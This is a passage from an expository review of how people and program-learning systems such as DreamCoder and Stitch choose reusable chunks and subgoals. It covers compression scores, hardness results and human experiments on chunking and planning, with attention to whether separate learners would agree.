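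This search finds the best single chunk by Stitch's own score, apart from a rare exception that never changed the result in Bowers and colleagues' preliminary tests. Stitch then rewrites all the programs with that chunk and searches for the next one. Its libraries were similar in quality to DreamCoder's, but it ran 1,000 to 10,000 times faster and used about a hundredth of the memory. On eight sets of drawing programs that were too large for DreamCoder, Stitch took between a fifth of a second and a minute on average.

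The drawback is that Stitch looks for patterns in programs as they are written. It would not detect on its own that 7 × 2 and 2 × 8 both double a number, because the 2 is in a different place. *AbstractBeam* (2024), a paper on a later library-learning system, describes Stitch as trading some completeness in compression for efficiency. Bowers and colleagues show that a little refactoring before the search can recover some of what Stitch misses, including the "do *f* to every number" chunk.

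### Three ways to count what a chunk saves

These systems all prefer short descriptions, but they don't measure the benefit of a chunk in quite the same way. McCarthy and colleagues charge a flat price *w* for each new entry, however long it is. DreamCoder and Stitch charge for the length of the chunk's definition. Stitch's score for a chunk *A* and a set of programs *P* is

U(*A*) = cost(*P*) − cost(*P* rewritten with *A*) − cost(*A*).

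Hernandez Cano and colleagues use a simpler compression utility, which multiplies the size of each chunk by the number of programs it appears in and adds up the results. To avoid counting the same symbols twice, they leave out appearances inside another chunk.

The table gives all three scores for the simplified building task, assuming that two of the towers share a two-block corner. Every symbol counts as 1, which leaves out the small amount that Stitch adds for joining symbols.

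| Candidate chunk | Saving before the flat price *w* | Saving minus definition length | Size × number of scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tower (4 blocks, 8 uses) | 24 | 20 | 32 |
| Shared corner (2 blocks, 16 uses in 12 scenes) | 16 | 14 | 24 |
| One scene (8 blocks, 2 uses) | 14 | 6 | 16 |

All three scores rank the tower first, the corner second and the scene last. After a single scene, however, they differ on whether the whole scene is worth storing. With a fixed penalty of 5, it is, because storing it saves seven symbols. If the length of the definition counts instead, it isn't, because the definition adds eight symbols. The third score again favours the whole scene, with 8 points to a tower's 4. As a further safeguard, DreamCoder and Stitch reject chunks that are useful in only one task. Two learners that both prefer short descriptions can therefore disagree about what to store early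 on, when a new pair most needs to agree.

### When the same preference gives different chunks

Two learners with the same formula may still penalize new entries differently. In the simplified task, from the same examples, a learner with *w* = 3 stores six scenes and a learner with *w* = 5 stores three towers. A learner with *w* = 30 stores nothing and continues to describe every block.

Starting primitives also matter, because they determine how much a chunk can shorten descriptions. Suppose one learner starts with single blocks and another already has pieces that each make up half a tower, perhaps from an earlier task. With *w* = 10, the first learner can cut the total description length from 96 to 54 by adding tower chunks. The second can already describe all twelve scenes in 48 symbols. Adding tower chunks would raise its total to 54, so it has no reason to add them.

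Agents that start with different functions can still develop similar libraries. For the list-processing and text-editing tasks, Ellis and colleagues gave DreamCoder standard functions for working with lists, such as one that applies an operation to every item. In another experiment, they gave it only a few primitives from a 1959 programming language, a general way to repeat a step, and 20 introductory programming tasks. It rebuilt many of the functions they had supplied elsewhere. But this took about five days on 64 processors, so partners working on a new task may not have time to overcome such differences.

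The order of the tasks can also have a lasting effect. Suppose a learner with *w* = 8 updates its library after every scene and never removes a chunk. If the two showings of each scene come one after the other, the learner doesn't store the scene after the first, because doing so would save seven symbols but add eight. The second showing raises the saving to 14, so the learner stores the scene. It ends up with six scene chunks.

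Now call the towers A, B and C, and suppose the scenes appear in the order AB, BC, CA, BA, CB, AC, then repeat in that order. By the fourth scene, A and B have each appeared three times, so a chunk for either one saves nine symbols and is worth adding. The learner adds a chunk for C after the fifth scene. When the scenes start to repeat, each already takes only two symbols, so a scene chunk would save just two symbols over both showings, and the learner keeps its three tower chunks.

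Both learners have seen the same twelve scenes and applied the same rule, but the first learner's library gives a total description length of 60 and the second's gives 48. If they had seen all the scenes before choosing chunks, both would have chosen the towers. Partners who learn as they go may therefore need similar experiences in a similar order, as well as similar preferences.

The search method can affect which chunks a system learns, even when the tasks and their order are the same. Ellis and colleagues gave the 20 introductory programming tasks to EC2, an earlier system with a simpler way of finding chunks. It learned 14 functions, while DreamCoder learned 11. EC2's functions were less general, and EC2 could not solve the harder tasks that involved pairing items from two lists.

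The formula does not distinguish between programs of equal length, such as 1 + (1 + 1) and (1 + 1) + 1. Ellis and colleagues designed DreamCoder's neural network to settle on one form of such programs. In one run, 97.9 percent of 500 sampled programs grouped additions to the right. With other random starting values, the network settled on grouping to the left. Each version is consistent with itself, but a right-grouping network and a left-grouping one would divide the same sum into different chunks.

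### Why finding the best chunk can be hard

Hernandez Cano and colleagues prove that finding the best chunk can be very hard, even when the learner wants only one chunk and the programs are extremely simple. Learners may therefore fail to agree even if there is a single best chunk, because they may not search long enough to find it.

In the proof, every program is a row of symbols, and all rows have the same length. A chunk is a template that fixes the symbols in some positions and leaves the others open, and one reference row determines which symbols it may use. The template's score is the number of fixed positions multiplied by the number of rows that match. A template with more fixed positions counts as longer, but it usually matches fewer rows.

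For example, suppose the rows are A A X, A A Y and A B X, with the first as the reference. The template "A _ _" matches all three rows and scores 1 × 3 = 3. "A A X" matches only one row and also scores 3. The best templates are "A A _" and "A _ X", which each match two rows and score 4. With three positions there are only seven templates to check, but the number roughly doubles with each extra position and exceeds 10¹⁵ at 50 positions.

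Hernandez Cano and colleagues show that the problem is *NP-complete*. A computer can quickly check whether a proposed template reaches a given score, but unless P = NP, no method can always decide in polynomial time whether such a template exists. Their proof shows that a fast method for finding templates would also solve a problem already known to be NP-complete.

That other problem can be put in terms of a kitchen. Given a list of which cooks can make which dishes, find a group of cooks and a group of dishes such that every cook in the group can make every dish, and the number of cooks times the number of dishes is as large as possible. To turn this into a template problem, make a row for each cook and a position for each dish. If the cook can make the dish, put the reference symbol in that position, and otherwise put a symbol that appears nowhere else. A template that fixes a set of dishes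 then matches exactly those cooks who can make all of them. Its score is the number of dishes times the number of cooks. (The full proof uses several copies of each row, but the idea is the same.)

The result depends on allowing gaps in chunks. If a chunk must be an unbroken run of steps with nothing left open, a procedure of eight steps contains only 36 possible chunks, and twelve such procedures contain at most 432. A computer can check them all almost instantly. Choosing a set of chunks is still more complicated than choosing one, because the value of each chunk depends on which others are in the library.

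NP-completeness also concerns the hardest cases, and many practical ones are easier. Stitch allows gaps and still found its chunks within about a minute on average in each set of drawing programs. In seven of the eight sets, Bowers and colleagues found that it had reached high-quality chunks within the first 10 percent of the search time. Stopping early may therefore make the chunks only slightly worse when some are clearly better than the rest.

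For larger problems, though, both people and computers need shortcuts, and the choice of shortcut affects what they learn. Hernandez Cano and colleagues compared three models that saved patterns while solving two sequences of grid puzzles. In the first sequence, each puzzle extended an earlier one. The second sequence had hidden components. Only the model that saved the intermediate patterns with the highest compression scores completed both. The model that saved only the finished pattern completed the first sequence but failed from the ninth puzzle onwards in the second, because it had never stored the parts it needed. The model that saved patterns at random failed on the last four puzzles of the first sequence.

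Two learners may be helped to agree as much by considering the same candidate chunks as by scoring them the same way. If both look only for unbroken runs of steps, they will compare the same short list and probably choose the same chunk whenever one is clearly best. If one also considers chunks with gaps, it may store "a bridge of any height" while its partner stores three separate bridges. Both would build those three correctly, and the difference might go unnoticed until someone asked for a fourth height. Experiments have to establish how closely people's choices follow any of these scores.

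## Whether people chunk procedures as the compression models say

Compression scores rank the possible chunks, but people may not choose the chunks that rank highest. Researchers have tested this with tasks that reveal the units people use: programming a robot, copying figures, writing building instructions and saving pieces of patterns. Participants worked alone in all these tasks, so any agreement among them came from similar biases or experience.

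A model can predict a group's choices well even if its members often disagree. Suppose half of a group stores one chunk and half stores another. A model that gives each chunk a probability of 50 percent describes the group perfectly, but two members picked at random will match only half the time. Most of these studies were designed to test models of chunking, and only some also show how often strangers chose the same unit.

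### A preference for reuse

Correa, Sanborn and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the hierarchical structure of human plans via program generation*, used Lightbot, a puzzle game in which players write a program for a robot. The robot has to switch on every light on a grid, and it can walk, jump, turn left, turn right or activate a light. Players can also define up to four subroutines, sequences of instructions that they can call with a single instruction. A subroutine is therefore a chunk that the experimenter can see. The analysis covered 171 people who had taken at most three college programming courses. Each worked on ten puzzles, started every puzzle without any subroutines, and could earn up to $0.40 per puzzle for a short program.

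Correa and colleagues first considered two simple preferences people might have, one for programs that make the robot take few actions and one for programs that contain few instructions. In one puzzle, a common solution took 18 actions, which would need 18 instructions if written out in full. The sequence "walk, walk, walk, activate light" occurs in it three times. Making that sequence a subroutine reduces the total to 13 instructions, with nine in the main program and four in the subroutine.

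Another program for the same puzzle also had 13 instructions but moved the robot fewer steps. Based on these two preferences, it should have been more popular, but fewer people wrote it. It called its subroutine only twice. In a different puzzle, the common program was longer than a rarer one that took the same route. The common program called one short subroutine many times, while the rarer one divided the work among several subroutines and called each less often.

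To explain these choices, Correa and colleagues proposed that each use of a chunk makes people more likely to use it again. Suppose a program has made *n* calls so far, *n*ₖ of them to subroutine *k*. The next call then follows this rule:

P(call *k* again) = *n*ₖ / (*n* + *α*)

P(create a new subroutine) = *α* / (*n* + *α*)

A small *α* means a strong preference for existing chunks. With *α* = 1, the probability of calling one subroutine four times in a row is 1 × 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4. The probability of calling one subroutine twice and then another twice is 1 × 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/24. The first pattern is six times as probable, even if the two programs are equally long. The full model also favours short programs, because every extra instruction lowers a program's probability.

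The table compares how well the models predicted the programs people wrote. It uses the Bayesian information criterion, which is lower for better predictions and here adds about seven points for each adjustable parameter.

| What the model favours | Bayesian information criterion |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | 43,419 |
| Short programs | 33,582 |
| Few actions | 31,769 |
| Short programs and few actions | 30,549 |
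| Reuse | 26,987 |
| Reuse and few actions | 25,680 |

Program length alone was a weaker predictor than the number of actions, even though the bonus depended on length. One of the two reuse models predicted best in every puzzle. But people didn't always reuse a chunk when they could. In one puzzle, they called a subroutine three times and then sent the robot straight to the last light, although a small detour would have let them call it a fourth time and shorten the program.

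The size of the preference for reuse is less certain than its existence. Before fitting the models, Correa and colleagues tidied 52 percent of the 1,668 programs. Among other changes, they inserted existing subroutines wherever these would fit and removed any that people had called only once. Both changes could make the reuse models fit better. When they repeated the analysis on the original programs, the combined reuse model still predicted best, but its *α* rose from 2.5 to 45. With the higher value, the probability that the next call creates a new subroutine after three calls to the same one is 94 percent instead of 46 percent.

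Correa and colleagues suggest that single-use subroutines could explain the change. More than a quarter of the programs contained one, although calling a subroutine only once makes a program longer. Some people may have used subroutines to organise their programs as well as to shorten them. The screen also showed empty subroutines, which may have encouraged people to use them more than they would in everyday planning.

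Participants rarely wrote the same program. Each puzzle drew between 32 and 125 different solutions, and the most common one came from 5 to 35 percent of participants. The chance that two randomly chosen people wrote the same program can't exceed the share who wrote the most common one, so it was at most 35 percent in the puzzle with the most agreement and at most 5 percent in the one with the least. Agreement on chunks was probably higher than agreement on whole programs, because two people can define the same subroutine but take different routes.

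People who wrote shorter programs defined more and longer subroutines (program length correlated −0.79 with the number of subroutines and −0.83 with their length). This pattern would arise if people penalized new chunks to different degrees, as the learners with different values of *w* do. Solutions also varied more in puzzles where the preferences for reuse and for few actions favored different programs (rank correlation 0.69 across the ten puzzles). Two people may hold both preferences and still choose different chunks because they weigh the preferences differently.

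Because subroutines did not carry over between puzzles, Lightbot could show reuse only within a task. *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning* (Zhou, Nagy and colleagues, 2026) used a similar rule with two libraries, one for the current melody and one for patterns from earlier melodies. In a new melody, the model was therefore more likely to reuse patterns that had been useful in earlier ones. When people learned real melodies note by note, they responded more slowly where the model placed a boundary between chunks. The two-library model also explained differences between individuals better than models with one library or none. If people learn this way, two people who learned the same tunes in a different order could divide a new one into different chunks.

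### How training changes the way people divide a figure

In *Learning abstract structure for drawing by efficient motor program induction*, Tian, Ellis and colleagues (2020) changed people's experience directly. They recruited 104 people, excluded two, and asked the rest to copy "letters" from an alien alphabet on a touchscreen. The order of the strokes showed how a person grouped the parts. For example, a person copying three vertical lines with circles on them might finish each line and its circles before starting the next, or draw all three lines first and then add the circles row by row.

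The researchers randomly assigned people to two training groups. Both groups copied figures with two to four vertical lines, but the other strokes differed. Group 1's figures had lines and circles stacked along these vertical lines, while Group 2's had horizontal objects, such as a dumbbell made of two circles joined by a bar. Each person copied 20 training figures, then 18 test figures mixed with 16 more training figures. Both groups copied the same test figures, which the researchers had designed to allow more than one grouping of strokes.

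People in Group 1 more often moved vertically from one stroke to the next, and people in Group 2 more often moved horizontally. Some people in Group 1, but nobody in Group 2, drew each vertical line and immediately added the objects on it, which Tian and colleagues call the "skewers" strategy. The assignment was random and the test figures were identical, so the training must have caused these differences, and it did so in a session of 15 to 20 minutes.

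To check whether Group 1 had learned only a habit of moving the hand up and down, Tian and colleagues trained new people on the same figures and then turned the test figures on their side. People with Group 1's training preferred horizontal movements. They had apparently learned to treat a line and its attached objects as a unit, whatever the line's direction, which is the kind of chunk someone could reuse in a new figure.

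Tian and colleagues then trained a version of DreamCoder on each group's figures. The two models started with the same primitives, including a line, a circle and operations for repeating and reflecting a drawing. Only the first learned vertical skewers, and only the second learned horizontal dumbbells. The test figures had nearly 12 strokes on average. The first model averaged 1.9 missing or extra strokes per figure, and the second averaged 0.35. Without training, DreamCoder could not solve any of the test figures.

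A short program was not enough to predict how people drew, because it doesn't fully determine the order of the strokes. Four vertical lines can be drawn in 24 orders. A program that draws one line and repeats it to the side leaves two, left to right or right to left, and compression gives no reason to prefer either. Tian and colleagues therefore added an estimate of motor effort. Among the orders that a program allows, the probability of an order *t* is proportional to

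exp(−*θ* · *φ*(*t*)).

Here *φ*(*t*) describes the order by four features: where it starts, how far the hand travels, in which direction, and how much of the movement is vertical. The weights *θ*, estimated from people's drawings, determine how much each feature counts. If drawing from right to left scores one unit higher in effort than drawing from left to right, people should draw from left to right about 2.7 times as often.

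The combined model matched people's drawings better than a model with only programs or only motor effort. It used the same average weights for both groups, so its different predictions for them came from the programs it had learned. But people still resembled others from their own training group more than they resembled the model. Tian and colleagues point to biases the model left out, such as differences in perception, motor skill and writing experience.

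Similar bodies and writing habits could lead two collaborators to do things in the same order even where compression leaves the choice open. But they could still differ, because a few dozen figures were enough to make strangers divide the same drawing differently, and even people with the same training used several strategies.

### The level that separate describers choose

Words can reveal someone's chunks more directly than stroke order can. In *Identifying concept libraries from language about object structure*, Wong, McCarthy and colleagues (2022) asked 465 people to write step-by-step instructions for drawing or building objects. The 2,000 computer-generated objects were divided into eight families of 250. Four families were line drawings (nuts and bolts, vehicles, gadgets and furniture), and four were block structures (bridges, cities, houses and castles). Each person saw 25 examples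 from one family and then described ten others from the same family. For each step, they used one text box to say what to add and another to say where to put it.

The researchers wrote every object as a program in four different libraries. For nuts and bolts, the smallest library had only basic shapes such as lines and circles. The next added polygons, such as a hexagon. The third added rings of shapes, and the largest added routines for almost the whole object, such as an outer shape with a ring of holes. Each library kept everything from the smaller ones, so larger libraries gave shorter programs but had more entries. Wong and colleagues measured the combined cost as

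cost = (entries in the library) + (average program length).

In general, this cost was lowest for the two middle libraries.

The researchers used a standard machine-translation model to find out which library best matched people's language. The model estimated how likely each word was to go with each part of a program, then predicted the words in instructions it had not seen. For example, if people write "drawer" mainly for objects whose programs call a drawer routine, a library with that routine will predict the word better than one with only lines. In most of the eight families, the libraries that best predicted people's words also had the lowest combined cost. People tended to name parts of intermediate size, such as wheels and windows.

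Compression predicts both this result and that of the block-tower experiment, where Architects came to name whole towers and hardly ever named parts. The Architects saw the same three towers again and again, so they could reuse a name for a whole tower. Wong and colleagues' describers never saw the same object twice, so a name for a whole castle would have been useful only once, while a name for a window could be reused in many houses.

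The match with the best-scoring library also depends on how the score weighs library size against program length. Because the formula uses average program length for a family of 250 objects, adding one entry to the library worsens the score as much as adding one symbol to every program, so *w* in the earlier formula is 250. A lower weight would favour larger libraries more. Wong and colleagues did not estimate the weight from people's behaviour, so their result shows that one reasonable value works well, but not that people use it.

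English already has words for wheels, windows and drawers, and most people have often seen these things as parts of something larger. Familiar vocabulary and a preference for compression would both lead people to name these parts. The four libraries also came from the hierarchy the researchers used to generate the objects, so the test could show which level people preferred, but it did not compare different ways of dividing an object at the same level.

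Wong and colleagues also did not measure how often two describers chose the same parts. They combined the words of everyone who described a family. If all 465 people completed the task, they produced 4,650 descriptions, or only about 2.3 per object. The pooled words could point to intermediate parts even if some people described every line and others named large assemblies. The study is good evidence that separate describers share a typical level, but much weaker evidence about whether a particular pair would agree.

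### Compressing the past or the future

All the scores so far use the tasks in front of the learner or those already completed. But people store chunks to use them later, and the best chunk for past tasks may not be the best for future ones. Hernandez Cano and colleagues distinguish two aims:

- **Retrospective compression** chooses the chunks that would most shorten the solutions found so far.
- **Prospective compression** chooses the chunks that the learner expects to shorten the whole series of solutions most, including those still to come.

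CU(*H*, *P*) is the compression utility of the chunks *H* for the programs *P*. A retrospective learner maximises CU(*H*, *P* so far), whereas a prospective learner infers likely later tasks from those so far and maximises the expected value E[CU(*H*, *P* in full)].

Their second puzzle sequence, which had hidden components, separates these aims. In the first sequence, which had 14 patterns, both aims led to useful choices. The second had 16 patterns in sets of four, and each set had its own hidden component. Each pattern combined that component with a basic shape by adding the shape, subtracting it, keeping only the overlap, or inverting the component before adding the shape.

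Suppose the hidden component has four parts and each finished pattern has five. After the first puzzle in a set, the finished pattern scores 5 × 1 = 5 and the component scores 4 × 1 = 4, so a retrospective learner with room for one chunk saves the finished pattern. Over the whole set, that first pattern still scores 5, but the component scores 4 × 4 = 16.

A prospective learner doesn't need to be certain that the component will return. If the probability that the other three puzzles use it is *q*, its expected score is 4 + 12*q*, which is more than 5 whenever *q* is above 1/12, or about 8 percent. A retrospective learner can catch up after the second puzzle, when the component scores 8, but only if its solution to that puzzle happens to contain the component. The two kinds of learner therefore differ most at the start of each set.

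People solved 92 percent of the puzzles in the first sequence and 82 percent in the second. Hernandez Cano and colleagues scored the saved patterns, or "helpers", by how much they would compress the full set of solutions. They also scored the best helpers a learner could have chosen with hindsight. In the first sequence, people and the retrospective model both came close to that best score. In the second, people stayed close to it and consistently scored above the retrospective model.

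OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2 wrote its helpers as short Python functions. They were less useful than people's, and the model scored lower in both sequences. It found some of the regular shapes that people also saved, but it built smaller libraries.

This comparison covers only one model at a low reasoning setting, which the researchers chose as the weakest in its family that could finish the puzzles. They gave one version the earlier targets and told it that the puzzles formed a series. They gave the other only the current target and any existing helpers, without mentioning the series, so it had little reason to prepare for later puzzles. People, by contrast, had to pass a quiz that covered how helpers carried over. People's helpers scored higher than those of both versions, including the one with the history, which is the fairer comparison.

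Language models can also produce different libraries for the same task. *From Abstraction to Action* (2026) compared libraries that models wrote for drawing on a tiled board with a library that people had designed. Two of the models' libraries covered nearly the same abstractions, but one wrongly treated the board as a rectangular grid, and that mistake made it worse than having no library. Two artificial partners could therefore have chunks for the same things and still misunderstand each other about where the pieces go.

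### From a pooled library to two people

Hernandez Cano and colleagues built the human library in these comparisons by counting, at each puzzle, how many people had saved each helper and keeping the most common ones, up to the size of an average person's library. They did the same for GPT-5.2, but the retrospective model always gives the same result, so it needed no pooling. Pooling was meant to remove mistakes and idle exploration, but it can also make a group look more consistent than its members. If 12 of 30 people save the hidden component and the other 18 each save something different, the component comes first in the pooled library although most people don't have it.

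Individual libraries varied, although Hernandez Cano and colleagues found significant overlap between them. They report 30 people in each experiment in the main text, but 26 and 25 after exclusions in an appendix, so it is unclear how many people contributed to the pooled libraries. The researchers did not build a working prospective learner, and their formula does not specify how someone would predict the coming puzzles. People may have noticed the pattern behind the sets and planned for it, but someone who just likes to save intermediate parts could have chosen many of the same helpers without predicting anything.

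Changing the rule behind the sets halfway through could separate these explanations. People who predict from earlier sets should at first save the wrong parts and then adapt, while people with a fixed preference for intermediate parts should keep saving them.

*Online library learning in human visual puzzle solving* gives more direct figures on agreement. It appears to report the same data as the first sequence, since the number of participants, their average age and their accuracy all match. For the first seven patterns, 53 to 64 percent of the people who created helpers saved the most common one. The share rose to 81 percent for the eighth pattern, 94 for the ninth, 82 for the tenth and 93 for the twelfth.

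Both partners in a pair need to have the chunk. If 53 percent of people save it, independently of one another, both members of a random pair will have it about 28 percent of the time. If 94 percent save it, both will have it about 88 percent of the time. Strangers who had solved the same puzzles in the same order could therefore share most of their useful chunks without communicating.

However, this agreement was relatively easy in the first sequence because the most useful chunk was often the finished pattern, which everyone could see on the screen as the target. The share of helper-creators who saved the target rose from 51 percent in the first half to 79 percent in the second half. In the second sequence, people had to find a component that was never the target, and we cannot tell from the pooled scores how many pairs of strangers would both have found it.

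## How the cost of planning picks subgoals

A preference for short descriptions gives a learner a reason to store a chunk only if it recurs. But people also divide tasks that they expect to do only once. Someone driving across an unfamiliar city may first work out how to reach the ring road, then how to get from there to the address. The ring road is a *subgoal*, an intermediate state that a planner aims for before the final goal. Choosing it makes the route easier to find.

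Suppose each step offers three options and the goal is eight steps away. A planner that checks every eight-step sequence has to check 3⁸ = 6,561. If it knows a place halfway along, it can search for a four-step route to that place and then a four-step route to the goal, which takes 3⁴ + 3⁴ = 162 sequences. If it knows three places that split the route into two-step stretches, the total falls to 4 × 3² = 36.

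The saving is large enough to allow some guesswork. A planner that tried 40 possible halfway places, with two new searches for each, would still cover only 6,480 sequences. But a badly placed subgoal can lengthen the route. If it lies six steps from the start and six from the goal, the two searches cover 1,458 sequences, but the route is 12 steps long instead of eight. A good subgoal therefore has to reduce search without adding much to the route.

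### Why doors make good subgoals

*Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy* (Solway, Diuk and colleagues, 2014) compared simulated agents that learned by trial and error to cross a grid of four rooms. An agent given routines for reaching the doorways found the shortest route much sooner than one that could only take single steps. An agent given routines for reaching the corners learned more slowly than the one with no routines.

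To find the best set of routines, Solway and colleagues imagined filling in all of an agent's choices at random. They scored each way of dividing the environment by the chance that these choices would produce the shortest route in every task:

score = (settings that give every shortest route) / (all possible settings)

For example, suppose ten trips share a stretch of four steps, with three options at each step. Without a routine, the agent has to get 40 choices right, which has a chance of 1 in 3⁴⁰, or about 1 in 10¹⁹. With a routine for the shared stretch, it has to get the four steps right once and then pick the routine from four options on each trip. The chance rises to 1 in (3⁴ × 4¹⁰), or about 1 in 85 million. But routines also add options to the search, as DreamCoder's chunks do, and few of the shortest routes use the routines for reaching corners.

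Solway and colleagues prove that the division with the highest score also minimises the geometric mean of the number of attempts an agent needs to find a solution. The same division gives the shortest code for the solutions, so here one hierarchy minimises both planning effort and description length.

In the four rooms, the best division cuts the grid at the doors. A door is a *bottleneck*, a place that every route between two well-connected regions has to pass through. Suppose two rooms have ten locations each and a single door between them. Someone who travels between two different locations chosen at random will change rooms, and so use the door, on an average of 10 out of 19 trips, or 53 percent. Two people who have never met and have made entirely different trips will each have used it on about half of them. Because the bottleneck is part of the building, both can settle on the door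 as a subgoal without any contact or a common word for it, as long as they have a similar tendency to plan around places that many routes share.

Solway and colleagues tested whether people find bottlenecks. Forty people learned the layout of an imaginary town with ten locations by practising which ones were next to each other. They never saw a map, and every location had three neighbours, so none stood out. They then chose where to put a bus stop that they could travel to from anywhere in town. After adjusting for chance, people chose the two bottleneck locations first 4.4 times as often as the others. If the adjustment was for the number of locations, about 52 percent of people chose one of those two. Two randomly paired people would then both have chosen a bottleneck location about 27 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent if everyone chose at random.

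A stop at the bottleneck is also close to everything else, so people could have chosen it without dividing the town into regions. Three smaller experiments reduce this doubt:

- Ten people learned another town and had to name any one location on the shortest route between two others. They tended to name the bottleneck.
- Another 21 people judged whether a given location was on the shortest route. They gave correct answers faster when it was the bottleneck.
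- A further 35 people solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The best division has one region for each position of the largest disk. When two solutions were equally short, 17 people usually chose the one that crossed a single boundary between regions, and seven usually chose the one that crossed two.

Bottlenecks are less helpful for choosing subgoals when a recipe has a fixed order. A cook who makes béchamel or velouté from butter and flour always passes through the raw paste and then the cooked roux, so both are bottlenecks. Bottlenecks alone therefore can't determine whether to divide the recipe after the paste is cooked, as Anna does, or before, as Carla does.

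### The same network with different histories

Tomov, Yagati and colleagues (2020) show in *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning* that people who know the same network don't all divide it in the same way, so the environment alone doesn't determine the cuts. In their model, a learner groups places into clusters, plans a route from cluster to cluster, and works out individual steps only within the current cluster. They estimate that with a billion places and nine well-chosen levels of clusters, such a planner needs about 19 units of time and memory to start moving in the right direction, compared with about a billion for a planner without clusters.

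The learner chooses its clusters by their posterior probability:

P(*H* | *D*) ∝ P(*D* | *H*) × P(*H*)

Here *H* is a way of grouping the places, and *D* is what the learner has seen, including connections, trips and rewards. The model favours a moderate number of clusters with many connections inside them and few between them. It also assumes that trips tend to start and end in the same cluster and that places in a cluster give similar rewards. The formula doesn't include the cost of planning, but Tomov and colleagues chose its assumptions partly because such clusters make planning easier.

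They tested the model with an imaginary subway line of ten stations in a ring, which has no bottleneck. People practised trips from station 1 to 3, from 4 to 6 and from 10 to 7, mixed with random trips. They then had to travel from 6 to 1, which takes five steps in either direction. If the practice trips had led them to group stations 1–3, 4–6 and 7–10, one direction would cross one boundary and the other would cross two. Of the 87 participants, 58 started in the direction that crosses one boundary.

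The researchers then removed station 10, which made the direction with two boundaries one step shorter. After similar practice, 53 of 78 new participants still set off the longer way. Among other participants who could see the whole map during the task, 44 percent went the longer way after this practice, compared with 23 to 25 percent after only random trips. Practice can therefore lead people to divide a network in a way that makes their routes longer.

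Rewards had a similar effect. In another version of the ten-station ring, neighbouring places gave equal rewards, and 102 of 174 people chose the direction that crossed fewer reward boundaries. The rewards did not affect which direction was shorter.

These experiments are good evidence that history affects planning but weaker evidence that people with the same history will agree. In the first experiment, two-thirds of people went one way and one-third the other, so two random participants would have made the same first move about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if they had tossed coins. The researchers also stopped the test trip after the first move, so they inferred people's clusters from a single choice between two directions.

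### Putting the cost of search into the formula

Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, took a more direct approach than the other two groups. (This is a separate study from the one with the Lightbot robot.) They chose a search method, counted how long it would run, and added that to the length of the route:

cost of a leg = steps in the leg + expected search time for the leg

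The planner picks the sequence of subgoals with the lowest total cost. The best set of subgoals minimizes the average of this total across all the trips someone might have to make. In the eight-step example, if each sequence counts as one unit of search time, the total is 8 + 6,561 = 6,569 for planning directly, 8 + 162 = 170 with the halfway place, and 12 + 1,458 = 1,470 with the detour.

To test this, the researchers drew 30 networks at random from 1,676 suitable ones, each with eight locations. They analyzed data from 806 people, with 21 to 30 on each network. The locations appeared in random order around a circle, with randomly assigned icons, so their positions on the screen did not indicate distance. During the trips, people saw only the connections from their current location. Short filler trips evened out how often people visited each location, so that the best subgoals were not simply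 the most familiar places.

For each of ten trips, people then chose a location they would visit on the way and said which location they would set as a subgoal. The table shows how much better each model predicted their answers than random choice did.

| Basis for predicting the subgoal | "Visit on the way" | "Set as a subgoal" |
|---|---|---|
| Share of shortest routes through the location | 4,666 | 5,598 |
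| Search cost, iterative deepening | 3,941 | 5,183 |
| Search cost, breadth-first | 3,403 | 4,413 |
| Solway and colleagues' regions | 3,073 | 3,930 |
| Tomov and colleagues' clusters | 3,056 | 3,679 |
| How often the person had visited the location | 2,673 | 3,223 |
| Search cost, random walk | 1,822 | 687 |

*Breadth-first search* checks all the places one step away, then all those two steps away, and remembers where it has been. *Iterative deepening* follows one route at a time up to a length limit, then starts again with a higher limit. It repeats a lot of work but needs little memory. A *random walk* keeps moving to a random neighbour until it reaches the goal.

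The best predictor was *betweenness centrality*, the share of shortest routes that pass through a location. Its definition doesn't involve search, but its predictions are close to those of iterative deepening. Correa and colleagues suggest that people may use something like betweenness as a shortcut, because working out the full search cost would take more effort than solving the task. Betweenness is also laborious to calculate exactly, so it is still unclear how people estimate it.

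The comparison is less favourable to the two older models than it may seem. These models divide a network into regions, and the researchers had to choose among several ways of translating each region into subgoals. For example, when a single location forms the bottleneck between regions, it isn't obvious which region it belongs to.

People who had never met chose similar subgoals. The average correlation between one person's choices and those of everyone on the same network was 0.71 for the question about subgoals and 0.63 for the question about places to visit. The subgoals people chose were less closely linked to the routes they had taken. When several routes were equally short, the one a person took was consistent with their later choice of subgoal 75.4 percent of the time, compared with 70.5 percent for a random choice among those routes. Several minutes separated the trips from the questions,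 which probably weakened the link.

### Different planners need different subgoals

The three search methods in the table work on the same networks but favour different subgoals. For a random walk, a subgoal never saves time. If every route passes through the subgoal, the walk takes just as long on average. Otherwise, the walk may reach the goal before the subgoal and have to keep going. So Correa and colleagues had to force this planner to use a subgoal before they could compare its choices with people's.

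A random walk that must use a subgoal generally does best with a location that has many neighbours, because it reaches such a location sooner. Iterative deepening does best with a location that lies on many shortest routes. In a building, the first might be the middle of a large room and the second a door with only two neighbours. Two agents that both know the building perfectly could therefore choose different subgoals because they use different search methods.

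Mistakes in navigation are also unusually easy to undo, because a traveller can turn back. In *Humans Select Subgoals That Balance Immediate and Future Cognitive Costs*, Binder, Mattar and colleagues (2025) studied block towers in which people could not move a block once they had placed it. The researchers estimated planning costs using *best-first search*, which always continues from the partly built tower that covers the most of the target. These costs had a rank correlation of 0.56 with people's planning times, compared with 0.35 for breadth-first search. The search method that best matches people may therefore differ between tasks.

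Binder and colleagues gave each subgoal, a rectangular part of the tower, the following utility:

*U* = *P* − *λC*

*P* is the share of the tower that the subgoal completes, *C* is the number of states that the search considers, and *λ* is the penalty for each state considered. Suppose one subgoal completes half the tower after a search of 20 states, and another completes a quarter after a search of two. With *λ* = 0.01, the larger subgoal has the higher value, 0.30 compared with 0.23. With *λ* = 0.1, the smaller one does, 0.05 compared with −1.5. Two builders who see the same tower and search it in the same way can therefore choose different levels of abstraction if they have different values of *λ*. When people chose between subgoals of equal size, they considered how hard each would be to plan and, apparently, how hard it would make the rest of the tower.

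### What cheap search might change

None of these studies tested how people and machines would divide the same task when search takes them different amounts of effort. But the models suggest that a machine that can search with far less effort may gain little from dividing a task where people do.

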